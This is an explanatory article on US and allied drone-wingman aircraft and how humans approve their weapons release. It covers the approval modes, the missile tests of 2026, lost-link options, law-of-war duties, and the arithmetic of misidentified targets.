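# Where humans are likely to keep approving attacks by drone wingmen and other uncrewed systems

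## What drone wingmen are and how people can control their weapons

A collaborative combat aircraft (CCA) is an uncrewed jet that flies with crewed fighters, uses its own software to carry out their crews' orders and may carry weapons. Many people call it a drone wingman, after the pilot who flies beside and supports a formation's leader. The US Air Force ordered two types into production in June 2026, and prototypes of both have since fired a missile. The software can fly the aircraft and help to identify targets, but a person decides whether to shoot. Air forces could keep that rule for every mission or relax it for some.

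*U.S. Air Force Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA)* (2025), a Congressional Research Service briefing for the US Congress, lists air combat, ground attack, electronic warfare, targeting and reconnaissance as possible missions. The main attraction of CCAs is that they would give the Air Force more aircraft. The US fighter fleet has shrunk since the 1990s, partly because aircraft cost so much, while China has built up long-range missiles and air defences. Air Force officials estimated that a CCA would cost about a third as much as a crewed fighter. They also expect much of the training to take place in simulators, so the aircraft would fly less and need less maintenance.

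Pilots see a more immediate use for drone wingmen as carriers of extra weapons. In the U.S. Air Force's *Senior Leaders hold Background Briefing on Collaborative Combat Aircraft* (2022), Maj. Gen. Scott Jobe, then director of plans and requirements at Air Combat Command, told reporters to think of a collaborative combat aircraft (CCA) as "an extension to your weapons bay". He added that at some point in an air battle a pilot may have to choose between pressing the attack and surviving, and that a commander can send an uncrewed aircraft past that point.

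A ground crew flies a remotely piloted drone such as the MQ-9 Reaper over a data link, whereas a person gives a CCA an aim and the aircraft flies itself. The U.S. Air Force slides *Collaborative Combat Aircraft* call the first approach "direct aircraft control" and the second "intent-based commands and monitoring". Jobe's examples of such commands from 2022 were simple: take off and land, work out a route and the fuel for it, orbit at a set altitude, and hold formation on an F-35. By October 2026 the commands had become tactical. ExecutiveGov, a trade news site, reported that an F-22 pilot gave a prototype broad instructions in flight, and the prototype's software turned them into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks.

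A Reaper's crew flies the drone and also aims and fires its weapons, so in normal use the aircraft cannot attack unless a person makes it do so. A CCA flies itself, so its designers have to build in human consent to fire as a separate step.

A cruise missile also flies itself, but it destroys itself in the attack, and people usually choose its target before launch. A CCA carries separate weapons and can bring them home unused, so sending it out does not commit anyone to an attack. A person may have an hour or more between take-off and weapon release to look at what the sensors have found and decide whether to attack, though they may have lost contact with the aircraft by then.

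Different people can control the aircraft at different stages. In the Air Force's slides, maintenance staff launch it, and it can receive tactical orders from several platforms during the mission. By late 2022, fighter pilots and air battle managers, the officers who direct fighters from a radar aircraft, had both controlled simulated CCAs. Air Force Materiel Command (2026) announced trials in August of portable control posts from five vendors. The person who approves firing could therefore be in a cockpit or some distance behind it.

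### The US programme and some others

General Atomics builds the FQ-42 Vengeance and Anduril builds the FQ-44 Fury. The production contracts of June 2026 make up Increment 1, the first round of the programme. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts* sets out the service's aims of more than 150 aircraft by the end of the decade and about 1,000 in the long run. Three months later, the Air Force added a goal of at least 500 by 2032, which *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032* (Trevithick, 2026) describes as a step up from the service's recent plans.

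Going from roughly 150 aircraft at the end of the decade to 500 in 2032 would take well over 100 deliveries a year. Anduril's new factory in Ohio has room to build up to 150 a year, according to Aerospace America (2026), so two manufacturers could meet the goal if Congress pays for the aircraft.

The price is classified. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production* quoted the programme's head, Timothy Helfrich, as saying it was no more than a third of an F-35's, or under roughly $30 million. In September, Defense Daily's *USAF Discussing CCA, Increment 2 Attributes* gave an Air Force estimate of $20 million for the air vehicle, excluding mission equipment.

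Testing of the two prototypes, the YFQ-42A and YFQ-44A, has moved quickly since they first flew in August and October 2025. A YFQ-42A crashed shortly after take-off in April 2026, and General Atomics resumed flights about six weeks later with a software fix. The YFQ-44A fired its first missile in July, and the YFQ-42A fired its first in November at a digital target, according to Indian Defense News' *Collaborative Combat Aircraft History* (2026). In December the Air Force sent two of each to Florida for Emerald Flag, their first large exercise with other forces, UA.News reported in *US Air Force drones head to first large-scale exercise in Florida*. The Air Force expects CCAs to enter service around the end of the decade. F-22 pilots are due to be the first to direct them from the air. Past proposals ranged from three to eight drones per crewed fighter, according to Trevithick (2026) in *Pilots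 ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones*.

The Air Force buys the aircraft separately from its mission autonomy software, which turns a human order into manoeuvres, sensor use and attack preparation. Different software keeps the aircraft flying. Six companies may compete to supply the mission autonomy software. Three of them, Anduril, Collins Aerospace and Shield AI, won funding in June for a first six-month contest, and the Air Force plans to choose a main supplier by summer 2027. In September, Helfrich told a webinar that the Air Force was "getting close" to narrowing the field, according to Shephard Media's *US Air Force CCA programme to achieve multiple milestones*.

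A common government standard makes such a contest possible by requiring any vendor's software to run on any of the aircraft. In February 2026 a Fury flew a set of test tasks under Shield AI's software, then switched to Anduril's in the air and flew them again. The ability to switch software matters more for the control of weapons than the choice of airframe, because long after buying the drones, an air force could change their software and its orders to let them do more or less without human approval.

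The Air Force is still developing concepts for Increment 2. Up to six designs could move forward, and the current round of concept work could end by May 2027, according to Novelly (2026), in *Up to six designs could move ahead*. Gen. Ken Wilsbach, the Air Force's chief of staff, told reporters in September that Increment 1 "is air-to-air". Asked in effect what should follow, he said of ground attack, "Maybe, maybe not." Other official descriptions of the programme also mention strikes and jamming, but air combat is the firm requirement for the first aircraft, and the Air Force may or may not buy CCAs that attack targets on the ground.

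The US Navy asked industry in August 2026 for ideas for a carrier-based CCA costing $30 million each, with two prototypes to qualify for carrier flying within three years, according to Military Times' *US Navy unveils new specs for carrier-based Collaborative Combat Aircraft* (2026). The Marine Corps expects its first Kratos MQ-58 Valkyries in 2029, according to TWZ's *USAF Orders Both General Atomics’ FQ-42 And Anduril’s FQ-44 Into Production*. Boeing developed the MQ-28 Ghost Bat for Australia, and it first flew in February 2021, according to Airforce Technology. General Atomics plans to manufacture variants of its own design in Germany.

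### The steps of an attack

Air forces divide an attack into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Finding means detecting an object, as when a CCA on patrol picks up a radar return. Fixing means working out where the object is and, as far as possible, what it is. Tracking means following it as it moves. In the targeting step, a person or a machine decides that the object is an enemy the force is allowed to attack, and chooses a weapon and an aircraft for the attack. Engaging covers the weapon's release and its flight to the target. Assessing means checking whether the weapon hit and whether the target needs another shot.

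Machines already do much of the early work. At Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, testers have used two XQ-58 drones as stand-ins for collaborative combat aircraft (CCAs). They began with navigation and safety checks, then had a drone intercept a single opponent beyond visual range. The software flying the drone ranged from fixed rules to deep reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. Later, an F-15E and an F-16 flew with both drones in a mock two-against-two fight.

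Software and people now share the work of targeting. Lt. Col. Matthew Borger of Air Combat Command told a conference panel in 2026 that software can help identify threats and recommend engagements, while operators confirm that the target is hostile and authorise the weapon's release. Maj. Trent McMullen, one of the Eglin testers, added that his team made the software request permission before each simulated shot, even when it had learned its tactics by itself. After launch, a real missile steers itself. Assessment again requires sensors and software, though a person who has to approve a second shot will want to see the result of the first.

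The human part of the attack has narrowed to a short stage between targeting and engaging, when a person decides whether the object is an enemy and whether the aircraft may fire at it. The debate about human approval is about these two decisions. The officers were describing tests and intended practice, since no CCA has yet entered service, and commanders on a test range don't face the pressure that might tempt them to skip these decisions in combat.

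### Three ways to give permission

A person can settle that question at different moments. Three arrangements cover most of the possibilities:

- Approval of each attack: a person permits every individual engagement before the weapon leaves the aircraft. The usual phrase is "human in the loop".
- Supervised engagement: the system attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it, or "human on the loop".
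- Pre-authorised engagement: a person permits in advance attacks on a stated kind of target, within a stated area and time, and the machine picks the individual targets.

If the human does not respond, the aircraft holds fire under approval of each attack but goes ahead under supervision. The difference matters greatly when the pilot is busy or the radio link fails, yet officials do not always distinguish between the two. At the 2022 briefing, Jobe promised a human "in or on the loop", which allows either. Brig. Gen. Joseph Kunkel was stricter at the same briefing, saying that a person would consent to weapons coming off the aircraft.

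The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, classifies weapons by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only "individual targets or specific target groups" that a human operator has selected, as quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention" by an operator. If an operator can watch and halt the system, it is classed as human-supervised but still counts as autonomous. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the 2023 version dropped the word "human" before "operator" in the second definition, but the directive defines an operator as a person, so the meaning stays the same.

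Whether a weapon counts as semi-autonomous or autonomous depends on whether a person or the machine selects the target, not on how advanced the technology is. A "fire and forget" missile finds its own way to its target, but it is semi-autonomous because a person chose that target. An FQ-44 armed with air-to-air missiles could be used either way. If an F-22 pilot sees a contact on the cockpit display, judges it hostile and marks it, and the FQ-44 then manoeuvres into position and fires, the FQ-44 is working as a semi-autonomous weapon system. If the pilot instead orders it to patrol a block of airspace for twenty minutes and shoot at whatever its software classes as an enemy fighter, it is working as an autonomous weapon system, because the machine selects the target.

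Pre-authorised engagement can fall on either side of the US line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons, depending on how narrow a group of targets has to be before it counts as specific. If the pilot points out a formation of four bombers and orders the FQ-44 to shoot them down, the weapon is semi-autonomous even if the software chooses which missile goes to which bomber, because the pilot has selected a specific target group. Permission to attack "the bombers that come through this valley tonight" is much harder to classify.

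Read literally, the word "can" in the definition would make a jet with target-picking software an autonomous weapon even when a pilot picks every target. The Congressional Research Service interprets the definitions as resting mainly on the operator's role, which suggests that the classification depends on how people use the aircraft. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, reported that an update of the directive was pending in August 2026 and complained that people routinely mix up the terms. The Air Force calls its CCAs "semi-autonomous", but it also uses the word for how they fly, so the label alone doesn't show how people will control their weapons.

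### Missions near troops and against air defences

Close air support (CAS) and suppression of enemy air defences (SEAD) show why one rule for human control may not suit every mission. CAS is air attack on enemies near friendly ground troops, coordinated in detail with those troops. It is one form of close-in fire, meaning fire from any platform at targets near friendly troops. The term does not refer to close-in weapon systems, the automatic guns that defend ships. SEAD means attacking, jamming or deceiving radars and missile launchers so that aircraft can operate.

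In close air support, choosing the wrong target can kill the soldiers the aircraft came to help. In suppression of enemy air defenses (SEAD), the target may be a radar that is guiding a missile at the aircraft, and delay can be the worse mistake. US policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" and allows the level to vary with the circumstances. The Air Force's public statements on collaborative combat aircraft (CCAs) do not rank missions by how much approval each will need. We can therefore only infer from the missions themselves where a person will still approve each attack and where commanders will settle for watching or for giving permission in advance.

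## How a drone wingman is given permission to fire

At the Air Force's 2022 briefing, Brig. Gen. Joseph Kunkel imagined an airman telling a drone which possible targets to spare and which to destroy, as in "live, live, die". Maj. Gen. Scott Jobe expected the airman to do this with "some sort of designation on a screen or a button" in the cockpit of a nearby aircraft, "at least early on", according to DefenseScoop's *‘Live, live, die’*.

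Jobe probably meant that where and how a person gives the order could change, so later aircraft might take it from somewhere other than a neighbouring cockpit. He told the same reporters that a person would stay involved "for the foreseeable future", because he saw no way to build a drone that chose its own shots, fought well and still respected the law of armed conflict. He also thought a person might have to approve some jamming or cyberattacks, which can do as much damage as a missile if they go wrong.

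Kunkel doesn't say what would happen to a fourth contact if the airman never labelled it, so the example could describe either approval of each attack or supervised engagement.

### One engagement, step by step

An engagement starts when someone gives the aircraft a task. In February 2026 an F-22 pilot told an MQ-20 Avenger, an older General Atomics drone that stands in for a CCA, to fly a patrol, change its route and carry out simulated attacks, according to The Aviationist's *F-22 Raptor Again Controls MQ-20 Avenger In New Autonomy Test* (2026). In an earlier flight the pilot had used a tablet, Defense One (2025) reported. People on the ground can also set the task. The War Zone's *YFQ-44 Fury Fighter Drone Wraps Contested Operations Test* describes Air Force operators using a rugged laptop to send orders to a YFQ-44A in flight. At this stage the person knows the plan and the area but not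 which aircraft the drone will meet, and can still change the task or call the drone home.

The drone then searches, and its software builds tracks. A track is an estimate of one object's position, speed and heading, updated whenever a sensor detects the object again. The sensor may be on the drone or on another aircraft that shares its data. The operator sees the tracks on the display but may never learn of contacts that the software discarded as birds, noise or duplicates. The operator can still turn the drone away or tell it to ignore a track.

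Next, the operator sees a possible target, perhaps with the label "hostile" and a suggested shot. The label alone gives a pilot little to check, but with enough time the pilot can compare it with the fighter's own radar, the planned positions of friendly aircraft and reports from a radar aircraft. McMullen, the tester at Eglin, wants to be able to find out after a flight why the software made a decision, as instructors do with pilots, according to Aerospace America's *Air Force pushes Collaborative Combat Aircraft from concept to combat readiness* (2026). That could improve the labels on later flights, but it wouldn't help the pilot decide during the current one.

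The operator consents by touching the track on the screen or pressing the button. The drone holds fire until then. To stop the shot after consenting, the operator has to send a message that reaches the aircraft in time.

The software now moves the drone into position and makes its final checks. The Air Force has not published these checks, but any fighter's fire-control system has to confirm that the target is within the missile's range, that the track is accurate enough to guide a missile and that the weapon works. This step takes seconds if the target is already in range and may take minutes if the drone has to fly towards it.

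A long wait makes the consent less reliable. The target may turn for home, or it may pass so close to another aircraft that the software swaps the two tracks, and consent to shoot down a bomber then applies to the wrong aircraft. Designers can reduce this risk by making the software cancel the consent and require new consent whenever it briefly loses the track. The operator can also withdraw consent while the link works.

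Once a missile is released, a person can do very little to stop the attack. The AIM-120, the radar-guided missile that both prototypes have fired, flies towards the target's predicted position and can receive corrections by data link on the way. It then switches on its own small radar and homes on the reflection from the target. The operator could have the drone stop sending corrections, which would make a miss more likely, but could not call the missile back.

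Testers have more control over a missile in flight than pilots do in combat. In *Eagle II fires first missile during live-fire event*, King reports that when a crewed F-15EX fired its first missile, at a target drone over the Gulf of Mexico, testers ended the missile's flight once they judged the shot a success. Missiles on test ranges usually carry a device for this purpose, which missiles loaded for war generally lack.

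### The tests of July, October and November 2026

In July a YFQ-44A drone wingman took off from Edwards Air Force Base in California and fired an AIM-120 missile over the Mojave Desert. Anduril's Mark Shushnar said that the company's Lattice software "ingested a target track", that an operator told the aircraft to engage and that it fired "as instructed", according to Breaking Defense's *In first, Air Force fires live shot off CCA wingman drone* (2026). New Atlas' *US Air Force makes its first wingman drone missile launch* (2026) reports that the operator was on the ground, but the Air Force's release mentions only "a human operator".

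In the YFQ-44A's live-fire test, the target existed only as data and the missile was inert, an Air Force spokesperson said in Air Force Times' *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (2026). Gen. Ken Wilsbach told Breaking Defense that the missile "was tracking the target" but declined to give details. The missile's radar had no aircraft to find, so the missile may just have followed course corrections from the drone.

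New Atlas also reported that the software had sought out the target and locked on to it. Shushnar's account suggests that the software only received an existing track. Either way, the test showed that a person's order could be relayed through the software to launch a missile, but not that the drone could find an enemy aircraft, distinguish it from a friendly one or hit it.

Other countries' drones had already hit physical targets. An Australian MQ-28 destroyed a jet-powered target drone with an AIM-120 in December 2025, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Australian MQ-28 CCA Downs Drone in Milestone Air-to-Air Test*. Defense Daily's *Ghost Bat CCA Fires AMRAAM In Manned-Unmanned Demo Against Fighter-Class Drone* reports that the MQ-28 flew with a crewed fighter and an E-7 radar aircraft. A Turkish Kizilelma drone had fired at a physical target earlier that month, according to Trevithick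 (2026), in *YFQ-44A Fury ‘Fighter Drone’ Has Fired Its First AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile*.

In the October test, an F-22 and a YFQ-44A took off from Edwards and met in flight, and the F-22's pilot sent the drone an updated mission plan over a tactical data link, according to Libertad Digital's *El futuro del combate aéreo pasa una prueba fundamental* (2026). The demonstration lasted several hours. *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (Stassis, 2026) reports that it included "simulated combat tasks", but the Air Force did not disclose what they were or which software the drone was using, according to Airforce Technology's *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test*. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the pilot looked at a target and approved a simulated shot. The pilot also directed only one drone, while the Air Force wants pilots to manage several.

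In November a YFQ-42A fired a missile from its internal weapons bay on a Navy range at China Lake, California. The YFQ-44A carries its missiles under the wings. General Atomics' *'Vengeance' First CCA to Fire Munitions from Internal Weapons Bay* (2026) focuses on how an internal bay makes an aircraft harder to detect on radar. *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition* (Stassis, 2026) reports that the target was again digital. Airforce Technology reported that earlier flights had checked that the aircraft carried out operators' commands precisely, but General Atomics did not say who gave the order to fire or where the target track came from.

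The July and November tests covered the launch, and the October test covered a pilot's orders in flight. In 2022, the Air Force described the fighter pilot's job as looking at an aircraft on the display and consenting to a CCA's missile shot. None of the public accounts describes a pilot doing this in the air with a real aircraft as the target.

### "Pilot-defined parameters"

Gen. Dale White, who oversees the Pentagon's most important weapons programmes, said the July test confirmed that CCAs can run the firing sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters" (U.S. Air Force, *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, 2026). In the same announcement, the Air Force promised that CCAs "will not autonomously employ weapons" and that the decision to release them "remains exclusively with a human operator".

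White's remark and the promise are compatible if a person sets the parameters and authorises the attack, and the aircraft then carries out parts of the sequence by itself. UK Defence Journal's *US Air Force drone fires AIM-120 in live test* interprets them this way. The drone would work out its own approach and when to launch, much as a missile steers itself after a pilot fires it.

How much the pilot decides depends on what they can enter as a parameter. Entering a single track limits the drone to an aircraft the pilot has looked at, while entering a category of aircraft gives permission in advance. The drone flies the same approach and fires the same missile in both cases.

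Before pilots could enter a category of target instead of a single track, an air force would need software that can identify targets reliably enough and an order allowing the change. Neither the software nor the order would be visible from outside. Officers at the 2022 briefing already hoped to reprogram a drone's behaviour between the first flight of the morning and the first of the night, according to The War Zone's *Autonomy With Limits Essential For Future Drones Air Force Generals Say*.

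The Air Force's wording leaves some room for approving categories of targets in advance, though it has not announced any plan to let pilots do this. In February 2026 it said that a human "retains authority over weapons release decisions" throughout development and testing, according to Breaking Defense (2026). That statement does not cover combat, and a commander who approves a category of targets in advance could claim to have retained authority. The July promise is firmer because it is not limited to development and testing and says the operator makes the decision. Most people would take it to mean one human decision for each attack, although the Air Force did not put it that way.

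### What an advance permission would contain

A pre-authorisation is only as safe as its limits. As an invented example, suppose an F-22 pilot leaves one FQ-44 to guard a tanker aircraft over the sea, where the pilot expects enemy bombers of a known type. The order might look like this:

| Limit | Invented order |
|---|---|
| Target class | Bombers of one named type |
| Area | A box 60 km by 40 km over the sea, above 5,000 metres |
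| Time window | 21:00 to 21:20 |
| Number of weapons | Two missiles |
| Required confidence | 95 per cent, with two kinds of sensor in agreement |
| No-strike list | Anything that sends a friendly or civilian identification code |
| Conditions for recall | The pilot's order, or 60 seconds without a data link |

At 21:06 the drone detects an aircraft inside the box. Both sensors match it to the bomber, the software rates the match at 97 per cent confidence, and the drone fires a missile without the pilot's approval. Three minutes later another contact scores 91 per cent, so the software refers it to the pilot, who can approve or refuse the shot. At 21:11 the drone identifies a bomber with 98 per cent confidence but does not fire because the bomber is 3 km outside the box.

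At 21:14 a damaged allied aircraft crosses a corner of the box. Its transponder, the radio that sends its identification code, is broken, and the software misidentifies it as a bomber with 96 per cent confidence. The aircraft meets every condition in the order, and the drone still has a missile. Only the pilot can prevent the attack, by noticing the mistake and withdrawing permission while the link works.

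A computer can follow limits on time, area and number of missiles almost perfectly, provided the drone knows its own position. Limits based on target class and confidence score are less reliable because they depend on how well the software recognises aircraft. Even good software can make many mistakes if few of the aircraft it sees are enemies.

Suppose the software recognises 95 of every 100 enemy bombers and mistakes 2 of every 100 other aircraft for bombers. If ten bombers and ten other aircraft cross the area the commander has chosen, it will on average pick out 9.5 bombers and 0.2 of the others, so about 2 per cent of its targets will be wrong. If one bomber and fifty other aircraft cross the area, it will on average pick out 0.95 bombers and one other aircraft, so just over half of its targets will be wrong. The software's error rates are the same in both cases, but the mix of aircraft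 is different. Choosing an area with few other aircraft, such as an empty stretch of sea, may therefore prevent more mistakes than improving the software.

Each limit involves a trade-off. A small box and a short window reduce the chance of hitting a friendly aircraft, but the enemy may fly around the box or arrive after the window closes. A higher confidence threshold prevents some wrongful attacks but lets more real bombers through to the tanker. The pilot has to settle these trade-offs before seeing any of the aircraft involved. If the pilot instead approves each attack, they can wait and judge the aircraft that appears.

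### Kill boxes and weapons control statuses

Commanders gave aircrews advance permission to attack long before software could act on such permission. A kill box is an area of ground and the airspace above it where, for a set period, aircrews may attack ground targets without checking each attack with the commander who set it up. This saves time when many aircraft are searching for targets across a large area. Crews still have to identify every target and obey the rules of engagement.

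Air defence units use three weapons control statuses. Under "weapons free", crews may fire at any aircraft they have not identified as friendly. "Weapons tight" limits them to aircraft they have identified as hostile, and "weapons hold" allows fire only in self-defence or on a formal order. If an unknown aircraft does not answer an identification signal, a crew may shoot it down under "weapons free", but under "weapons tight" the crew must first find other evidence that it is hostile.

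The pilot's order in the example combines the area and time limits of a kill box with the positive identification required under "weapons tight". The current rule for CCAs is closest to "weapons hold", because the aircraft has to wait for an order. The Air Force's July promise includes no exception for self-defence, and a CCA has no crew aboard to protect.

The older permissions went to people, who looked at each target before they fired. A pilot in a kill box may notice that a supposed tank is a farm vehicle and hold fire. If a commander gave the same kill box to a CCA and let it choose targets, the aircraft would fire without a call to headquarters or a pilot's look at the target. An air force that cites kill boxes as a precedent for pre-authorisation would need to show that its software can check targets and hold fire as a pilot would.

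### When the data link fails

Lost link is the state of an uncrewed aircraft that can no longer exchange data with its operator. The cause might be enemy jamming, a hill in the way, a broken radio or the loss of the fighter whose pilot was in charge. Designers have to decide in advance what the drone will do, since nobody will be able to tell it at the time. They have three main options:

- Return: the drone breaks off and flies home, or to a place where it can expect to regain contact.
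- Hold fire: the drone carries on with its patrol or its sensor work but does not shoot.
- Continue under the last permission: the drone may still attack within the limits that a person set before the link failed.

Flying home is the safest choice for bystanders and friendly forces, but it lets an enemy remove drones from a battle by jamming their radios. A drone that stays and holds fire can still collect information or distract the enemy, though it cannot use its missiles to protect anyone.

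The third option makes jamming less useful to the enemy but leaves the operator unable to stop an attack. In the tanker example, the pilot could no longer save the damaged allied aircraft. The drone would also receive no news of a ceasefire or a change in the plans of friendly aircraft. The 60-second rule in the pilot's order is a compromise under which the drone keeps its permission to fire during a brief interruption but loses it after 60 seconds.

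A link can also fail just after a person has consented to an attack. Suppose the pilot approves an attack on a bomber, the radio goes dead ten seconds later, and the drone needs two more minutes to get within range. If the drone goes ahead, it is attacking a target that a person selected, so the weapon would still count as semi-autonomous under the US definition. But the pilot can no longer cancel the attack, and two minutes is long enough for the target to surrender, turn away or get mixed up with another track. A cautious designer could make every consent expire after a short time, and immediately if the link fails.

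Even when the link works, an enemy might fake communications with the drones. Aerospace America reported that speakers at the 2026 panel with McMullen acknowledged this risk. A false permission to fire could kill someone, whereas a false "return" order would take an aircraft out of use for the day, so designers may want stronger proof of who sent an order to attack than of who sent an order to stop.

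The Air Force does not appear to have said publicly what a missile-armed CCA will do when it loses its link. In July it promised that a human operator "maintains command and control of the platform at all times," but it could not keep that promise if contact were lost completely. Taken strictly, the promise would require the drone to hold fire until someone regained control.

Developers intend mission autonomy products such as Shield AI's Hivemind to keep the aircraft useful when communications are poor, according to Army Recognition's *U.S. Air Force deploys open autonomy system*. Without a link, a drone can still keep formation, avoid threats or continue to search, none of which requires permission to fire.

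## What makes one mission easier to automate than another

A commander who lets a machine pick targets has to give the order before anyone has seen them, so a good order depends on how much people can know in advance. Five features of a mission affect this: how distinctive the target's signature is, who else is nearby, how fast the situation changes after someone gives permission, how long a person has to decide, and whether the radio link will hold. This list is an inference, as air forces do not appear to have published one. It overlaps with Just Security's factors for deciding how much human judgement is appropriate, which include the time available, the operating environment and the ways a weapon might fail.

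Commanders want automation when decision times are short or links are unreliable, but how well a machine chooses depends mostly on how distinctive the target's signature is, who is near it and how quickly the situation changes. A drone over a crowded road may have only ten seconds to act, which would put its commander under pressure to let software make a decision it is likely to get wrong.

### The five features

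A target's signature is the set of traits that a sensor can measure, such as its shape, heat, speed and radio emissions. Few other objects share the signature of a large warship. But a pick-up truck carrying rockets under a cover looks much like one carrying pipes, and software can tell them apart only if a sensor detects a difference. Even recognising a target's type may not be enough. Russia and Ukraine both fly the MiG-29 and the Su-27, so a program that identified either fighter perfectly would still need other evidence of whose it was.

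When people or objects are near the target, the software may mistake one of them for the target, or it may choose correctly and the weapon may still hit them. Better recognition reduces only the first risk, because the second depends on the size of the explosion and the accuracy of the weapon.

The situation can also change between the approval and the attack. In an example from Just Security, a brigade sends a swarm of drones after a tank formation that aerial reconnaissance found twenty minutes earlier, and the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. A tank driving at 40 km/h can get 1 km from its old position in ninety seconds, but about 13 km in twenty minutes, which means searching a circle of more than 500 square kilometres. The commander approved an attack on a particular formation, and it is unclear whether the drones may hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged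 to it, or whether the commander would be responsible if those attacks broke the law.

In an imagined case on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education website, a commander has ninety seconds to authorise a strike. An ally's software has recommended the target with a confidence of 0.94, after the ally's analysts spent sixteen hours studying activity there. The legal officer has thirty seconds to give advice. The commander has never met the analysts and has time for a question or two, but cannot repeat their work, so approving the strike largely means trusting other people and their software.

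Some deadlines depend on how quickly a threat arrives. A cruise missile that flies at 900 km/h and first appears on radar 25 km away will arrive in 100 seconds, and the defenders' missile needs part of that time to reach it. Commanders set other deadlines when they decide how many targets to attack on the first day. Extra time helps only if the person approving the attack can use it to learn something, for instance by turning another sensor towards the target.

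A person can stop a mistaken attack only while messages reach the aircraft. When Ukraine attacked Russian airfields in June 2025, operators selected the targets on their screens, but according to Just Security the drones could adjust their route and identify targets even after losing the radio signal. Russia's V2U, a loitering munition (a weapon that circles an area until it finds a target and then dives on it), can reportedly select and attack targets without any operator. Losing the link does less harm when little can change before the strike, so a drone heading for a lone warship in mid-ocean probably needs less correction than one heading for a truck in a town.

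### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

These features matter legally as well as practically because of three duties in the law of war. Their main written source is the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified it but accepts that many of its rules bind all states as customary law. US, British and NATO policies describe human control in different words, but The Cove finds that they all rest on the same three duties.

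Distinction means directing attacks only at fighters and military objectives. An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Software is best at identifying an object's nature, because a tank is military equipment wherever it is. Use is harder to detect, because a school can become a military objective while troops fire from it and stop being one after they leave, though the building looks the same from above. Attackers must also spare soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight, and those soldiers still wear the uniform that the software has learned to recognise.

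Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians and their property would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. The law provides no formula for comparing the two. A commander might accept some risk to a passing car to destroy a launcher that is about to fire on a city, but not to destroy an empty fuel truck. Lawyers judge the decision by what the attacker could reasonably have expected beforehand, so a bad outcome does not prove that the attack was unlawful.

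Precautions are the steps an attacker must take to protect civilians. They include doing everything feasible to verify the target, choosing weapons and methods that reduce civilian harm, and warning civilians when circumstances permit. Attackers must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that civilian harm would be excessive. A person or system therefore has to keep monitoring the target after the attack is ordered. If the communications link fails, only the aircraft's own software can detect that a bus has stopped beside the target.

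People can do part of this work before launch, but every feature also has a part that they can know only at the time.

| Feature | What people can partly settle before launch | What depends on the moment |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | How well the software recognises known types in tested conditions | Whether this object is disguised, damaged, surrendering or in civilian use |
| Who else is nearby | An area where few civilians or friendly forces normally go | Whether a bus, an ambulance or an allied patrol has entered it |
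| Speed of change | An expiry time that suits the kind of target | Whether the target has moved or lost its military value |
| Time to decide | Likely warning times, and the questions to ask first | How late the sensors find the target, and how many others appear with it |
| Radio link | Expected coverage, and what the drone does without it | Whether jamming or a hill cuts the link during the attack |

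### Whether a commander can judge proportionality in advance

Legal scholars disagree about how much of the right-hand column a commander may decide beforehand. *"Out of the Loop"* (2013), by the military lawyers Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher, argues that the law does not require a person to make the judgement at the moment of attack. Armed forces already use standard methods to estimate civilian harm, and software could run similar calculations. Before launch, a person could set a cautious limit on civilian harm for each kind of target, and the machine would hold fire whenever its estimate exceeded that limit.

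Human Rights Watch rejected that approach in *Losing Humanity* (2012). It argued that proportionality depends on what a reasonable commander would do in a particular case, and that programmers could not prepare a machine for every case. Marco Sassòli, a Swiss professor of international law, is more open to autonomous weapons. But he pointed out in 2014 that the military advantage of an attack depends on the commander's plans and the progress of the battle, so even a perfectly programmed machine would need constant updates about both.

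To illustrate his objection, suppose a commander allows up to two expected civilian deaths for each rocket launcher destroyed, because the launchers threaten a landing that night. At midnight the commander calls off the landing. Destroying the launchers now has much less military value, so an attack that was proportionate earlier may be excessive. A drone that lost its communications link before then would still apply the limit of two.

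The scholars also differ over what counts as one attack. If a permission covers twenty launchers over six hours, the commander could treat the whole operation as one attack and weigh its total expected harm against its total advantage. If each launcher counts as a separate attack, a single judgement made in advance looks much weaker. A permission for one aircraft formation over ten minutes is easier to defend under either view, because the commander can foresee nearly everything that might happen.

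Judging proportionality in advance seems safest where an attack is expected to cause almost no harm to civilians, such as on an empty stretch of sea rather than in a town. Even if the target's military value later falls, the attack is unlikely to become disproportionate, because there is so little civilian harm to weigh against that value. The drone still has to identify the target correctly in either place.

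### The arithmetic of mistaken attacks

A short formula gives the general rule behind the earlier figures for bombers and other aircraft. Call every object that the software examines a candidate, and let p be the share of candidates that are lawful targets. Let s be the chance that the software declares a true target to be one, and f the chance that it declares something else to be a target. Then:

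share of declared targets that are real = sp / (sp + f(1 − p))

The term sp represents the correct declarations and f(1 − p) the false ones. This example again uses 0.95 for s and 0.02 for f. If 900 of 1,000 candidates are lawful targets, the software correctly declares 855 of them and wrongly declares 2 of the other 100, so about one attack in 430 is a mistake. If only 300 of the 1,000 are lawful targets, it declares 285 correctly and 14 wrongly, and about one attack in 21 is a mistake.

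Finding more of the real targets would hardly help. With p at 0.3, raising s from 0.95 to a perfect 1 would only reduce mistakes from one in 21 to one in 22. To get back to one in 430, engineers would have to cut f from 2 in 100 to about 1 in 1,000. Using the existing software in an area where nine candidates in ten are lawful targets would achieve the same rate, if such an area exists.

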